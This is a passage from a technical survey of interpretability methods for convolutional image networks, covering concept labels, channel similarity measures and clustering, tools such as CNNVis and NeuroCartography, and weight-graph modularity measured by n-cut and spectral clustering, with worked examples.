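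All of these correlations are low. Even 0.18 corresponds to only about 3% of the variation in a channel's activations. This is partly because crowdworkers made errors and partly because a label that either applies or doesn't can't match activations that vary by degree. But in the automatic test on ResNet-50, Linear Explanations reached a correlation of 0.29 when it used an average of 4.4 class labels per unit, compared with 0.18 for a single class label. Many channels therefore seem to need more than one concept, so a single-word label is a poor summary even when the word is correct.

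Most of this evidence comes from late layers, where names of animals and objects are most likely to fit. Oikarinen and colleagues note that Network Dissection might do better in earlier layers or in networks trained on scenes, because Broden's vocabulary suits them better. In middle layers, an analyst can use automatic labels to choose which channels to examine, but should measure how well each label correlates with the channel's activations on new images before relying on it.

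## Which channels respond alike?

Scores and labels describe channels one at a time, so they don't show that a layer has ten snout detectors unless all ten get the same label. Clustering by activation groups channels that respond to the same images, or at the same places in those images, without requiring labels for what they detect. If 512 channels fell into 60 groups, a person could look at one channel from each group in half an hour.

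The analyst has to choose how to represent a channel as a list of numbers, how to measure the similarity of two lists, and which algorithm forms the groups. Any of these choices can change which channels end up in the same group.

### Representing a channel

The simplest way to represent a channel is as a column of the activation matrix, with one number per image. *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (2022) fills each column with the channel's maximum activation on every image in a test set, then compresses the columns with PCA to plot each channel as a dot.

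To save computing time, *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) averages each channel's activations over all training images of a class. Its tool, CNNVis, therefore represents a channel by ten numbers on CIFAR-10, one for each class. These averages leave out all differences within a class. If one channel responds to cars seen from the front and another to cars seen from the side, both can have the same average for "automobile" even if they never respond to the same photograph.

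Short lists of responses can also match by chance. If the class averages of 512 channels were independent random numbers from a normal distribution, about 360 of the 130,816 pairs would still have a correlation above 0.8 over ten classes. Such coincidences are very unlikely when the lists cover thousands of images.

Other methods keep only the images on which a channel responds most, or compare whole activation maps position by position.

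### Measuring similarity

Two common measures are cosine similarity and the Pearson correlation. For channels with activations $a_i$ and $b_i$ on image *i*, they are

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},\qquad r(a,b)=\cos(a-\bar a,\;b-\bar b)$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the channels' means. The Pearson correlation is thus the cosine after subtracting each channel's mean. Rank correlation replaces the activations with their ranks and calculates the Pearson correlation of those. Top-image overlap divides the number of top images that two channels share by the number that appear in at least one of their lists.

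Suppose three channels have these activations on five images:

- A = (0, 0, 0, 4, 2)
- B = (0, 0, 0, 2, 1), which is half of A
- C = (3, 3, 3, 7, 5), which is A plus 3

The cosine of A and C is 38 / (√20 × √101) = 0.85. The table also shows each measure's value for two unrelated channels, assuming their values before ReLU are independent and normally distributed around zero.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | Unrelated channels |
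|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlap of top two images | 1 | 1 | near 0 in a large dataset |

All four measures ignore the difference in scale between A and B, which is useful because the next layer's weights can cancel it. Only cosine distinguishes A from C. This makes sense if zero means "not detected", since C responds to every image and A to only two. But cosine is also positive for unrelated channels, because activations after ReLU can't be negative. Two channels with a cosine of 0.3 may therefore be unrelated, while a Pearson correlation of 0.3 over thousands of independent images is unlikely to arise by chance.

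In a real layer, raising a filter's bias by 3 would not usually turn A into C, because ReLU set the first three values to 0 however far below zero they were. If A's values before ReLU were (−5, −1, −2, 4, 2), the higher bias would produce (0, 2, 1, 7, 5). The Pearson correlation and the cosine between this output and A would both be 0.96.

A single image can dominate the Pearson correlation. If two unrelated channels each have a standard deviation of 1 on 1,000 images, and both reach 30 on one additional image, their correlation rises from about 0 to 0.47. Rank correlation hardly changes, but it gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones. If A's three zeros were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 instead, the rank correlation with the original A would fall to 0.89, while the Pearson correlation would stay above 0.99.

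Top-image overlap uses only the strongest responses, so it can't show whether two channels differ at moderate activations. Pearson correlation over many images is probably the safest choice for a first pass, with rank correlation as a check for outliers.

### Opposite and shifted detectors

All of these measures can miss channels that a person would put in the same family. Suppose two channels have exactly opposite weights and no bias, so that one detects edges from dark to bright and the other detects edges from bright to dark. Before ReLU their values are *z* and −*z*, so their correlation is −1. After ReLU they are never active at the same position, so their cosine is 0, and their correlation is about −0.47 if *z* is normally distributed around zero. An algorithm that uses 1 − *r* as the distance will place them further apart than two unrelated channels. An analyst can find such pairs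 by using values from before the ReLU and treating strong negative correlations as similarity.

Comparing activation maps position by position can also miss channels that detect the same pattern with a small shift. Two filters may have the same weights, except that one filter's are a column further to the right within its window. Their activation maps are then the same apart from a shift of one position and small differences at the border. For a thin vertical line, the maps may not overlap at all, so their cosine is 0. The maximum activations per image are still nearly identical, so their correlation across images is close to 1. Allowing small shifts before comparing the maps would also find this match, but it takes more computation and makes chance matches more likely.

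### Forming the groups

Agglomerative clustering starts with every channel in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Suppose two snout detectors are 0.1 apart, a fur detector is 0.3 from one and 0.5 from the other, and a wheel detector is 0.9 from all three. The snout detectors merge first. The distance from the fur detector to this pair is then 0.3 under single linkage (which uses the closest members), 0.5 under complete linkage (which uses the furthest), and 0.4 under average linkage. Under all three, the fur detector joins the pair next and the wheel detector joins last.

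The merges form a tree, which the analyst cuts at some height to get groups. With average linkage, a cut at 0.2 gives three groups here and a cut at 0.6 gives two. Single linkage can produce long chains in which each channel resembles the next but the two ends have little in common.

K-means requires the analyst to choose the number of groups, *k*, in advance. It places *k* centres, assigns each channel to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its channels, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Suppose four channels have the activations (9, 1), (7, 1), (1, 8) and (1, 6) on two images, and the first two channels serve as the starting centres. The first round puts the last three channels together, with a mean of (3, 5). In the second round, (7, 1) is closer to (9, 1) than to this mean, so it changes groups. The centres move to (8, 1) and (1, 7), and the algorithm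 stops. Other starting points can lead to different final groups, so analysts usually run it several times.

K-means uses Euclidean distance, which depends on scale. A and B are 2.2 apart, while A and a channel with responses ten times as large as A's are 40 apart. Scaling every list to length 1 removes the effect of scale, because the squared distance between two lists then equals 2(1 − cosine). Subtracting each list's mean first replaces the cosine with the Pearson correlation. The analyst has to leave out dead channels, since a list of zeros can't be scaled to length 1.

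### How many groups are there?

The total squared distance from channels to their centres can't be used to choose *k* by itself, because its best possible value falls or stays the same with every additional group. One alternative is the silhouette score. For each channel, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its group, and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is

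$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A channel with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5 scores 0.6. The analyst tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one with the highest average score. But the score is defined only for two or more groups, so this procedure cannot show that a layer has no groups.

Both algorithms also return groups when none exist. Agglomerative clustering always has a closest pair to merge, and k-means assigns every channel to a centre. Suppose many points are spread evenly along a line, so that there is no natural boundary between them. K-means with *k* = 2 cuts the line in the middle, which removes 75% of the variance and gives an average silhouette of 0.63. These numbers look like good evidence for two groups even though the points form none.

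A clustering algorithm could easily divide a continuum of channels in a convolutional layer into separate groups, such as curve detectors for gradually changing orientations. The groups may still be convenient for browsing, but the analyst shouldn't treat the boundary between them as a fact about the network without checking whether it persists on other images and disappears in randomised data.

### CNNVis

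CNNVis groups channels using either k-means or mean shift. Mean shift repeatedly moves each point towards the average of its neighbours, and points that end up together form a group. The analyst doesn't set the number of groups directly, but has to choose the neighbourhood size, which affects it. Users can also drag a channel into another group. In one session, an expert found a colour-patch detector in a group of stripe detectors and moved it to a group of other colour detectors.

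Liu and colleagues developed the tool over a year with six deep learning experts. In one case study, an expert compared CIFAR-10 networks of different widths. The base network, with ten convolutional layers, had a test error of 11.33%. A version described as four times as wide had a test error of 12.33% and clearly overfitted, with a training loss of 0.04 and a test loss of 0.51. In the wider network's lower layers, the expert found groups of channels with nearly the same top patches and very similar activations, and concluded that these layers contained redundant channels.

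The conclusion is plausible, but the expert didn't remove any of these channels to see whether accuracy fell. He compared activations averaged over ten classes, and these averages can be similar even for channels that detect quite different patterns, especially in early layers. The exact width is also unclear. Making every layer four times as wide should multiply the number of weights by about 16, but the reported number rose only from 1.05 to 4.22 million.

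The network with a quarter of the base width had an error rate of 17.39%, and some groups in its last convolutional layer mixed classes. In one group, the top patches showed trucks for three channels and a car for another. Liu and colleagues treat such "impure" groups in high layers as a sign that the network confuses the classes. But CNNVis groups channels by their class averages. It would therefore tend to produce pure groups in any layer with class-selective channels, so purity is weak evidence that the channels detect the same thing.

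In the most useful case study, a network's training had stalled. The expert saw whole groups of channels with zero activation for every class, and more of them in higher layers. This simple pattern led to the diagnosis that most of the weights were negative, so the ReLUs received mostly negative inputs and the channels stopped learning. Adding batch normalisation fixed the problem and brought the error rate down to 9.43%, which confirmed the diagnosis.

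### NeuroCartography

*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) grouped the channels of InceptionV1 without comparing every pair. The first of its two stages is based only on which images activate each channel most strongly.

For each channel, the method finds the 200 ImageNet images with the highest maximum activation. It estimates the overlap between these sets with min-hashing, which shuffles all the images and records the first one that belongs to each channel's set. Two channels have the same first image with probability equal to their overlap *s*, because the first image from either set is equally likely to be any image in the two sets, and the channels match only if it belongs to both.

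The method uses 2,000 bands of three shuffles each. It groups two channels if all three first images match in at least one band, which happens with probability

$$P=1-(1-s^3)^{2000}$$

Two channels that share 50 of their top 200 images have an overlap of 50/350 = 0.14 and almost certainly end up together. With 26 shared images the chance is about even, and with ten it is 3%. The first stage is deliberately permissive, so it may group car detectors with road detectors because cars and roads appear in the same photographs.

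The second stage separates such channels by position. It takes up to 100 of the group's top images and marks where each channel's activation is above zero. It then compares the marked areas using the same ratio of intersection to union as Network Dissection. Another round of hashing, with 20 bands of 15, has a 99% chance of grouping two channels on a given image if this ratio is 0.9, but only a 9% chance if it is 0.7.

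The second stage is less strict than it seems because a match on one image is enough to join two channels. If two unrelated channels are each active at a random 95% of positions in an image, their expected overlap is already 0.90. Such dense activation is probably rare in deep layers, where most activations are zero, but may be more common in early layers. Requiring matches on several images would be safer.

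The groups include channels 460 and 483 of layer mixed4c, which both respond to dogs' noses. Curve detectors with different orientations stay together in the first stage but separate in the second, because each responds to a different part of a curve. These detectors perform the same function for different orientations, so whether separating them is an error depends on what the analyst wants.

Park and colleagues tested the groups with 244 crowdworkers. Each question showed example patches for six channels. In most questions, five channels came from one group and the sixth was an intruder drawn at random from the rest of the network. Participants selected the patches that belonged together, without knowing how many there were.

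| Source of the group | Wrongly included patches | AUC | Similarity of participants' descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCartography | 11.8% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Hand-picked | 6.1% | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Random channels | 30.6% | – | – |

The AUC measures how well the share of participants who included a patch separates members from intruders. For comparison, descriptions of different sets had an average similarity of 0.30. The automatic groups were thus somewhat less clear than the hand-picked ones but much clearer than random sets. The 30.6% shows how readily people find a theme among unrelated patches.

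The test was fairly easy because the intruders were random channels from anywhere in the network. These are often edge or texture detectors, which stand out among dog faces. An intruder from a similar group in the same layer would have tested whether the boundaries between groups are in the right place. The study also used only highly activating patches, so it doesn't show that grouped channels behave alike at moderate activations.

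### When objects occur together

NeuroCartography also learns a vector for each channel, moving the vectors of channels that share a top image closer together and pushing those of randomly chosen channels apart. "Dog face" and "dog tail" detectors should therefore end up near each other, although they detect different things. Closeness can reflect associations in the dataset as well as similarities between detectors.

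The same confusion affects any correlation calculated per image. Suppose that out of 100 photographs, 22 activate a wheel detector, 24 activate a car-window detector and 20 activate both. If each channel is either on or off, their correlation is 0.83. Comparing activation maps by position separates these two channels, because wheels and windows are in different places. It doesn't separate a detector of brown fur from a detector of dogs' bodies, because both are active at the same positions in most photographs of brown dogs. Separating those requires images with only one of the two features, such as photographs of black dogs or brown bears.

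Watermarks show the opposite pattern, because they appear on photographs of almost anything. In the learned representation, channel 337 of layer mixed5b and several other watermark detectors form a small cluster far from all other channels. Finding this cluster did not require searching for watermarks. But a watermark detector may have other uses. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a channel in a different network, VGG-16, that helps recognise several classes through watermarks on their photographs. The network also uses this channel for pumas' whiskers and spiders' webs. Removing every channel in a watermark cluster could therefore harm legitimate predictions.

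### Similar activations, different uses

Achtibat and colleagues compared channels by activation and then checked how the network used them. They worked with the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, trained on ImageNet. For each channel *q*, they took a set $X_q$ of *k* reference images and compared its activation map $z_q$ with that of another channel *p*:

$$\rho_{qp}=\tfrac12\left(c_{qp}+c_{pq}\right),\qquad c_{qp}=\frac1k\sum_{x\in X_q}\cos\big(z_q(x),z_p(x)\big)$$

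Averaging over both channels' reference images matters because the result can depend on which images are used. If *p* responds to all buttons and *q* only to round ones, the maps may agree well on *q*'s reference images but poorly on *p*'s. The maps are taken after the ReLU, so ρ lies between 0 and 1 and can't distinguish opposite detectors from channels that never respond together.

One cluster included channels 7, 94, 357 and 446, whose reference images show keyboard keys, telephone buttons and similar small tiles. The four channels activate similarly, so they might be redundant. To test this, Achtibat and colleagues used Concept Relevance Propagation, which estimates how much each channel contributes to a given class's score.

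The method starts from the class score and distributes it backwards through the layers as "relevance". Each unit passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of input *i* multiplied by its weight to unit *j*, and $z_j$ is the sum of these products. If two inputs contribute 5 and −1 to a unit with relevance 2, they receive relevance of 2.5 and −0.5. Concept Relevance Propagation passes relevance only through the channels the analyst selects, so the result shows where in the image those channels supported or opposed the class.

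On an image of a remote control, channels 7 and 94, which respond most strongly to round buttons, had positive relevance for the correct class. Channel 357, which responds most strongly to laptop keys, had negative relevance, and channel 446 had none. On a laptop, the signs of the first three were nearly reversed. Channel 446 was important for typewriter keyboards. The network seems to use small differences between these channels to tell similar objects apart, so merging them could remove a distinction it needs.

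This is a clear counterexample to the assumption that similar activations mean redundancy, but it doesn't show how common such cases are, because Achtibat and colleagues examined one cluster in detail and illustrated it with a few images. Relevance is also a form of attribution, which can disagree with ablation. A good follow-up would be to ablate channel 357 and check whether laptop scores fall while remote-control scores rise.

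### Channels that belong to several groups

Methods that put each channel in exactly one group describe polysemantic channels incompletely. Suppose a channel's response is the sum of a cat signal and a car signal that are independent and vary equally. Its correlation is 0.71 with both a pure cat detector and a pure car detector. A small difference in the images decides which group it joins, and the grouping leaves out its response to the other concept. Park and colleagues acknowledge that NeuroCartography can't split such a channel.

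Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, address this by grouping parts of a channel's response instead of the whole channel. They tested the method on ResNet-50 and InceptionV1 with images from the ImageNet validation set. It analyses one class at a time:

1. Cut the images of the class into overlapping patches of three sizes, about 2,500 in total.
2. Start from the class output and find the 16 channels in the layer before that influence it most. Repeat this for each of those channels, down through the network.
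3. For each selected channel, take the 50 patches that activate it most. Describe each patch by the average activation of every channel in a layer.
4. Split the 50 patches into "semantic groups" with agglomerative clustering, choosing the number of groups by silhouette.
5. Average the descriptions within each semantic group, and cluster these averages across channels. A channel joins every cluster that contains one of its semantic groups.

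If 30 of a channel's top patches show petals and 20 show wings, the channel can belong to a petal cluster through the petal patches and a wing cluster through the wing patches.

The search in step 4 starts at two groups, so the method splits even a channel that responds only to petals. This may do little harm, since step 5 can put both halves back into the same cluster. A more important limit is that all the patches come from one class. When the method analyses sports cars, the patches won't include the cat faces that activate a cat-and-car channel. The method can separate the different things a channel responds to within one class, but polysemanticity also includes responses to different things across classes.

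Cao and colleagues tested the selected channels by turning them off. In one late layer of InceptionV1, this reduced accuracy to almost zero, while turning off the same number of randomly chosen channels had little effect. This confirms that step 2 finds important channels, but it doesn't test the grouping.

The class "bee" provides more direct evidence. In a late layer of ResNet-50, the method found groups of channels for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Most images that the network wrongly classified as bees strongly activated the petal and background groups. Turning off either group changed these predictions greatly, while turning off random channels made almost no difference. When a group was turned off, the bee score also fell most for photographs that showed the expected subject. At least for this class, the groups therefore had the effects that their patches suggested.

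Cao and colleagues didn't compare these groups with ones formed from whole channels, so the benefit of splitting the responses first remains unmeasured. They also note that using only the top patches leaves out weaker responses. A channel whose second subject activates it only moderately may still end up in a single group.

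## Do the weights divide channels into modules?

Grouping channels by their activations requires a set of images, and different images may produce different groups. An analyst can avoid this by using the weights to look for modules, which are groups of channels with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network. If the channels for animals and the channels for vehicles formed two modules, the analyst could study each almost as a separate, smaller network.

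### From kernel slices to a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents a trained network as a graph whose nodes are the channels of the hidden convolutional layers. An edge joins two channels in adjacent layers, and its weight is the sum of the absolute values in the kernel slice between them. Channels in the same layer are not joined, so a module has to span at least two layers. The graph leaves out the input, the biases and the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

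A slice with −1, 0, 1 in each of its three rows gives an edge of weight 6. If batch normalisation follows the convolution, Filan and colleagues multiply the edge weight by γ/σ, the learned scale divided by the output channel's standard deviation. With σ = 3 and γ = 0.5, it falls from 6 to 1. Without this adjustment, a channel with large weights would seem strongly connected even though the normalisation cancels their size.

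### The normalised cut

The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how well a division of the graph into *k* groups separates it:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $X_i$. The degree of a channel is the total weight of its edges, and the volume vol($X_i$) of a group is the sum of its channels' degrees. A low n-cut means most of the connection weight is inside the groups.

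Suppose one layer has channels a1 and a2, and the next has b1 and b2. The edges a1–b1 and a2–b2 have weight 4, and the edges a1–b2 and a2–b1 have weight 1, so every channel has degree 5.

| Split | Weight of cut edges | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {a1, b1} and {a2, b2} | 2 | 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4 |
| {a1, b2} and {a2, b1} | 8 | 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6 |
| {a1, a2} and {b1, b2} | 10 | 10/10 + 10/10 = 2 |
| {a1} and the other three | 5 | 5/5 + 5/15 = 1.33 |

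The natural split has by far the lowest n-cut. Dividing by volume penalises the split that isolates a1, even though that split cuts less weight than the crossed one.

Filan and colleagues show that the n-cut divided by *k* is the probability that a randomly chosen connection leaves its group. The group is chosen at random first, and then one of its connections is chosen with probability proportional to its weight. This probability is 20% for the natural split and 80% for the crossed one.

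### Spectral clustering step by step

Trying every division of a real layer to find the one with the lowest n-cut is impossible, because even 512 channels can be split into two groups in about 10¹⁵³ ways. Spectral clustering finds a good division by first solving an easier problem.

1. Put the edge weights into a matrix *A* with one row and one column per channel, and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix *D*.
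2. Find the *k* solutions of (*D* − *A*)*u* = λ*Du* with the smallest λ. Each solution *u*, called an eigenvector, gives every channel one number, and λ is its eigenvalue.
3. Describe each channel by its *k* numbers, one from each eigenvector.
4. Group these descriptions with k-means.

The method works because the eigenvalue can also be written as

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_{\text{edges }(i,j)}A_{ij}\,(u_i-u_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i\,u_i^2}$$

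where $d_i$ is the degree of channel *i*. To make λ small, strongly connected channels need similar numbers.

In the four-channel case, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 1.6 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 assigns 1 to every channel, so it doesn't separate them into groups. The eigenvector for 0.4 assigns 1 to a1 and b1, and −1 to a2 and b2. With *k* = 2, the descriptions are therefore (1, 1) for a1 and b1 and (1, −1) for a2 and b2, and k-means recovers the natural split. The eigenvalue 0.4 equals the n-cut only because the example is symmetrical. In real networks, the algorithm gives an approximate answer.

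The analyst still has to choose *k*. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues. In the example, this gap lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and indicates two groups. Filan and colleagues used 12 clusters throughout. They checked other values on fully connected networks, where 4, 7 and 10 clusters gave similar results but 2 did not.

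### Are trained networks more modular than shuffled ones?

Any uneven set of weights allows some divisions that are better than others, so a low n-cut alone is weak evidence of learned structure. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each network with shuffled copies, which serve as a null model. For every pair of connected layers, they keep the same edge weights but randomly reassign them to pairs of channels, then cluster each copy.

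The four-channel graph would fail this test. Its weights 4, 4, 1 and 1 have six arrangements. The best split has an n-cut of 0.4 in two of them and 1.10 in the other four. A shuffle therefore matches the original one time in three, and only a larger graph could provide evidence of structure.

All six ImageNet networks passed. Five had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles, and the p-value for Inception-V3 implies that its n-cut was lower than those of 99 of its shuffles. Dividing the n-cuts by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leaves the cluster.

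| Network | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Weight leaving, trained | Weight leaving, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

The differences are small. In ResNet-50, training lowered the share by half a percentage point relative to the shuffles. This is still about 60 standard deviations, because the shuffles vary so little. Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut, but so do its shuffles, so nearly all of its apparent modularity comes from its branched design and distribution of weights. In the VGG networks, most of the connection weight leaves the clusters. These results are good evidence that training arranges the weights non-randomly, but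 they don't show that the networks consist of separate parts.

Smaller networks gave mixed results. Filan and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 five times with each of several methods. Some methods used dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, and some used an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. They measured each network before and after pruning, which removed up to 90% of the weights.

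| Training method | Pruned | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| Dropout | no | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | no | 8.55 | 2.10 | 0 of 5 |
| Dropout and L2 | no | 8.36 | 8.25 | 1 of 5 |
| Neither | yes | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| Dropout | yes | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | yes | 8.70 | 1.73 | 0 of 5 |
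| Dropout and L2 | yes | 6.14 | 7.99 | 4 of 5 |

Only the combination of dropout and pruning reliably produced networks more clusterable than their shuffles. Without dropout, the shuffles were far more clusterable than the trained networks. This may be an artefact of very uneven weights. If a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero, shuffling scatters the large ones, and a few channels can end up connected almost exclusively to each other. Each of these tiny groups has a low cut. In some fully connected networks, Filan and colleagues saw small, nearly disconnected groups push the n-cut close to zero, and they retrained those networks. The n-cut can therefore be low even if the main part of the network is not divided.

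In small convolutional networks with three layers of 64 channels, pruning never produced a network that was more modular than all its shuffled versions. Training with an L2 penalty and no pruning did in all ten cases, five on handwritten digits and five on pictures of clothing. So the effect of a training method doesn't carry over reliably from one convolutional network to another.

Filan and colleagues also tested whether modules arise when a task has separate parts. They gave the small network two images in separate input channels and trained it to output the sum of their class numbers, modulo 10. The network could process each image in its own module before adding. As a control, they used two images of the same class, with that class as the label. The networks trained on the sum were somewhat more clusterable than the control networks, but only four of the ten unpruned ones were more clusterable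 than all their shuffles, and none of the pruned ones were. This weakly supports the idea that independent subtasks produce modules in the weights.

### Do the clusters matter to the network?

Clusters in the graph would be more interesting if removing one had a distinctive effect. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, using clusters from two kinds of graph. One was the weight graph. In the other, each edge was weighted by the squared rank correlation between two channels' responses before the ReLU. Because the correlation is squared, channels that respond in opposite ways can be grouped together, whereas ordinary activation clustering would place them far apart. Hod and colleagues clustered each graph either across the whole network or around one layer at a time.

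A cluster can span many layers, so they studied the part of each cluster within a single layer. They compared each part with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. This controls for size and layer, since removing more channels usually does more damage and some layers are more sensitive than others.

They measured a group's importance by how much test accuracy fell when they removed it. To measure its coherence, they synthesised an image to activate the whole group and recorded how strongly the group responded. If one image can activate all the channels in a group, those channels probably respond to related things.

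Two summary numbers describe the results, and they can disagree. The Fisher statistic shows whether unusually many clusters rank near the top among their random groups. Let *p* be a cluster's rank as a fraction, close to 0 for the most important or coherent. The statistic is

$$F=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

It averages 0.98 if the clusters are no different from random groups. The effect measure instead compares each cluster's score, *x*, with the average score of its random groups, μ. It is 2*x*/(*x* + μ), averaged over clusters, which gives 1 if there is no difference and 1.2 if each cluster scores 1.5 times its random average.

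Suppose half the clusters are more important than all 19 random groups and the other half less important than all of them. With 20 possible ranks, *p* is 0.025 for the first half and 0.975 for the second. The Fisher statistic is (3.69 + 0.03)/2 = 1.86, far above 0.98, although the typical cluster may be no more important than a random group.

Each cell in the table gives the Fisher statistic followed by the effect measure. An asterisk marks Fisher statistics that were not significantly above 0.98.

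| Measure and network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance: small CNN, digits | 1.29 / 0.84 | 1.10* / 0.81 | 1.73 / 1.08 | 1.46 / 0.94 |
| Importance: VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 1.15 / 0.81 | 1.40 / 0.93 | 1.56 / 0.96 |
| Importance: VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 2.15 / 1.17 | 1.89 / 1.13 | 1.66 / 1.06 |
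| Importance: ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.29 / 0.97 | 1.30 / 0.98 | 1.31 / 0.98 |
| Coherence: small CNN, digits | 1.10* / 1.00 | 1.02* / 1.00 | 1.09* / 0.93 | 1.05* / 0.93 |
| Coherence: VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 / 0.87 | 1.00* / 1.01 | 2.34 / 1.33 | 2.67 / 1.38 |
| Coherence: VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 / 1.04 | 1.90 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.07 | 1.85 / 1.06 |
| Coherence: VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 / 1.06 | 2.23 / 1.10 | 1.87 / 1.05 | 2.01 / 1.08 |

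The two numbers agree for VGG-16 on ImageNet. Its clusters are more important than random groups on average. The clusters from weights do at least as well as those from activations, even though the weight method never runs an image through the network.

For ResNet18 and the CIFAR-10 network, the Fisher statistics for importance are high but the effect measures are below 1. This means some clusters are unusually important, but the typical cluster matters less than a random group. This may be because clustering separates channels with strong connections from nearly unused ones. A cluster of strong channels would rank near the top in importance and a cluster of weak ones near the bottom, even if neither performed a distinct function. Comparing clusters with random groups that have the same total connection weight, as well as the same size and layer, would help rule this out.

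Groups of redundant channels could also produce high scores. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy isn't the whole explanation, because clustering by activation should detect redundancy more easily than clustering by weights, yet it doesn't reliably give better scores. This argument is reasonable for the ImageNet networks but less convincing for coherence in the CIFAR-10 network, where activation clusters did much better than weight clusters.

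The clusters rarely specialised in particular classes. For each group of channels, Hod and colleagues calculated the difference between the largest and smallest fall in class accuracy when it was removed. In VGG-16 on ImageNet, the Fisher statistics for this difference were only 0.49 to 0.70, so removing a cluster affected the classes more evenly than removing random channels. If the clusters do perform subtasks, many classes probably share those subtasks.

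### What the graph leaves out

A low n-cut shows that connections are concentrated within groups, but not what the groups compute. InceptionV1's polysemantic cat-and-car channel, for example, may have strong edges to both whisker and wheel detectors in the layer before. Spectral clustering could easily put all of them in one module, although whiskers and wheels have no common function. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this research that studied fully connected networks, warns that it provides almost no understanding of what the modules do. Hod and colleagues recommend their tests for choosing which groups to examine, not for identifying a group's function.

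Taking absolute values also discards the sign of each connection. A fur detector that excites a dog channel and a wheel detector that inhibits it can have equally heavy edges to that channel. Grouping all three may be sensible, because inhibition is part of how the network recognises dogs, but an analyst would be wrong to assume that they detect similar things. Adding up the slice loses its spatial pattern. The slice with −1, 0, 1 in each row and a slice with 2/3 in all nine places both give an edge of 6, although the first detects a difference between left and right and the second averages its input.

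*Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses a score that increases with positive connections within a module and decreases with negative ones, after subtracting the amounts expected from each unit's total connections. The paper studies recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back as inputs. Applying the score to a convolutional layer would require a rule for slices that contain both positive and negative weights.

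The n-cut also depends on each channel's arbitrary scale. In the four-channel example, if we multiply b1's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its edges to a1 and a2 grow from 4 and 1 to 40 and 10. The n-cut of the natural split rises from 0.4 to 0.70, although the network computes the same function. The adjustment for batch normalisation doesn't remove this problem, because we can still multiply a channel's γ and shift β by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10.

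Other clustering algorithms also have problems. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that the Louvain algorithm splits modules in fully connected networks into pieces. Louvain compares the graph with one in which any two nodes could be connected, but a layered network connects only adjacent layers. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tested a modularity algorithm on small models that use several separate frequencies, so the desired modules were known. The algorithm separated the frequencies in some models but not reliably, which is a reason for caution in convolutional networks, where the correct modules are unknown.

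### When the architecture creates the groups

Channels in convolutional networks form the clearest groups where designers have already divided the layers into branches, parallel paths that receive no input from each other for some layers. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that channels of the same kind gather in one branch. In AlexNet's divided first layer, one half learned black-and-white edge detectors and the other colour detectors. The same division appeared when the network was retrained, when other networks had two early branches, and when the training images were photographs of places.

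InceptionV1's 5×5 branches provide numerical evidence that related channels group together. In layer mixed3a, the 5×5 branch has 32 of the 256 channels but contains all nine detectors that distinguish black-and-white from colour. If the nine were placed at random, the probability of this would be about 1 in 400 million. In mixed3b, the branch has 96 of the 480 channels and contains all 30 curve-related ones, which would have a probability below 1 in 10²⁰ under random placement. The researchers sorted the channels by eye and calculated these probabilities after noticing the patterns, but correcting for the many patterns they could have noticed wouldn't make chance a plausible explanation.

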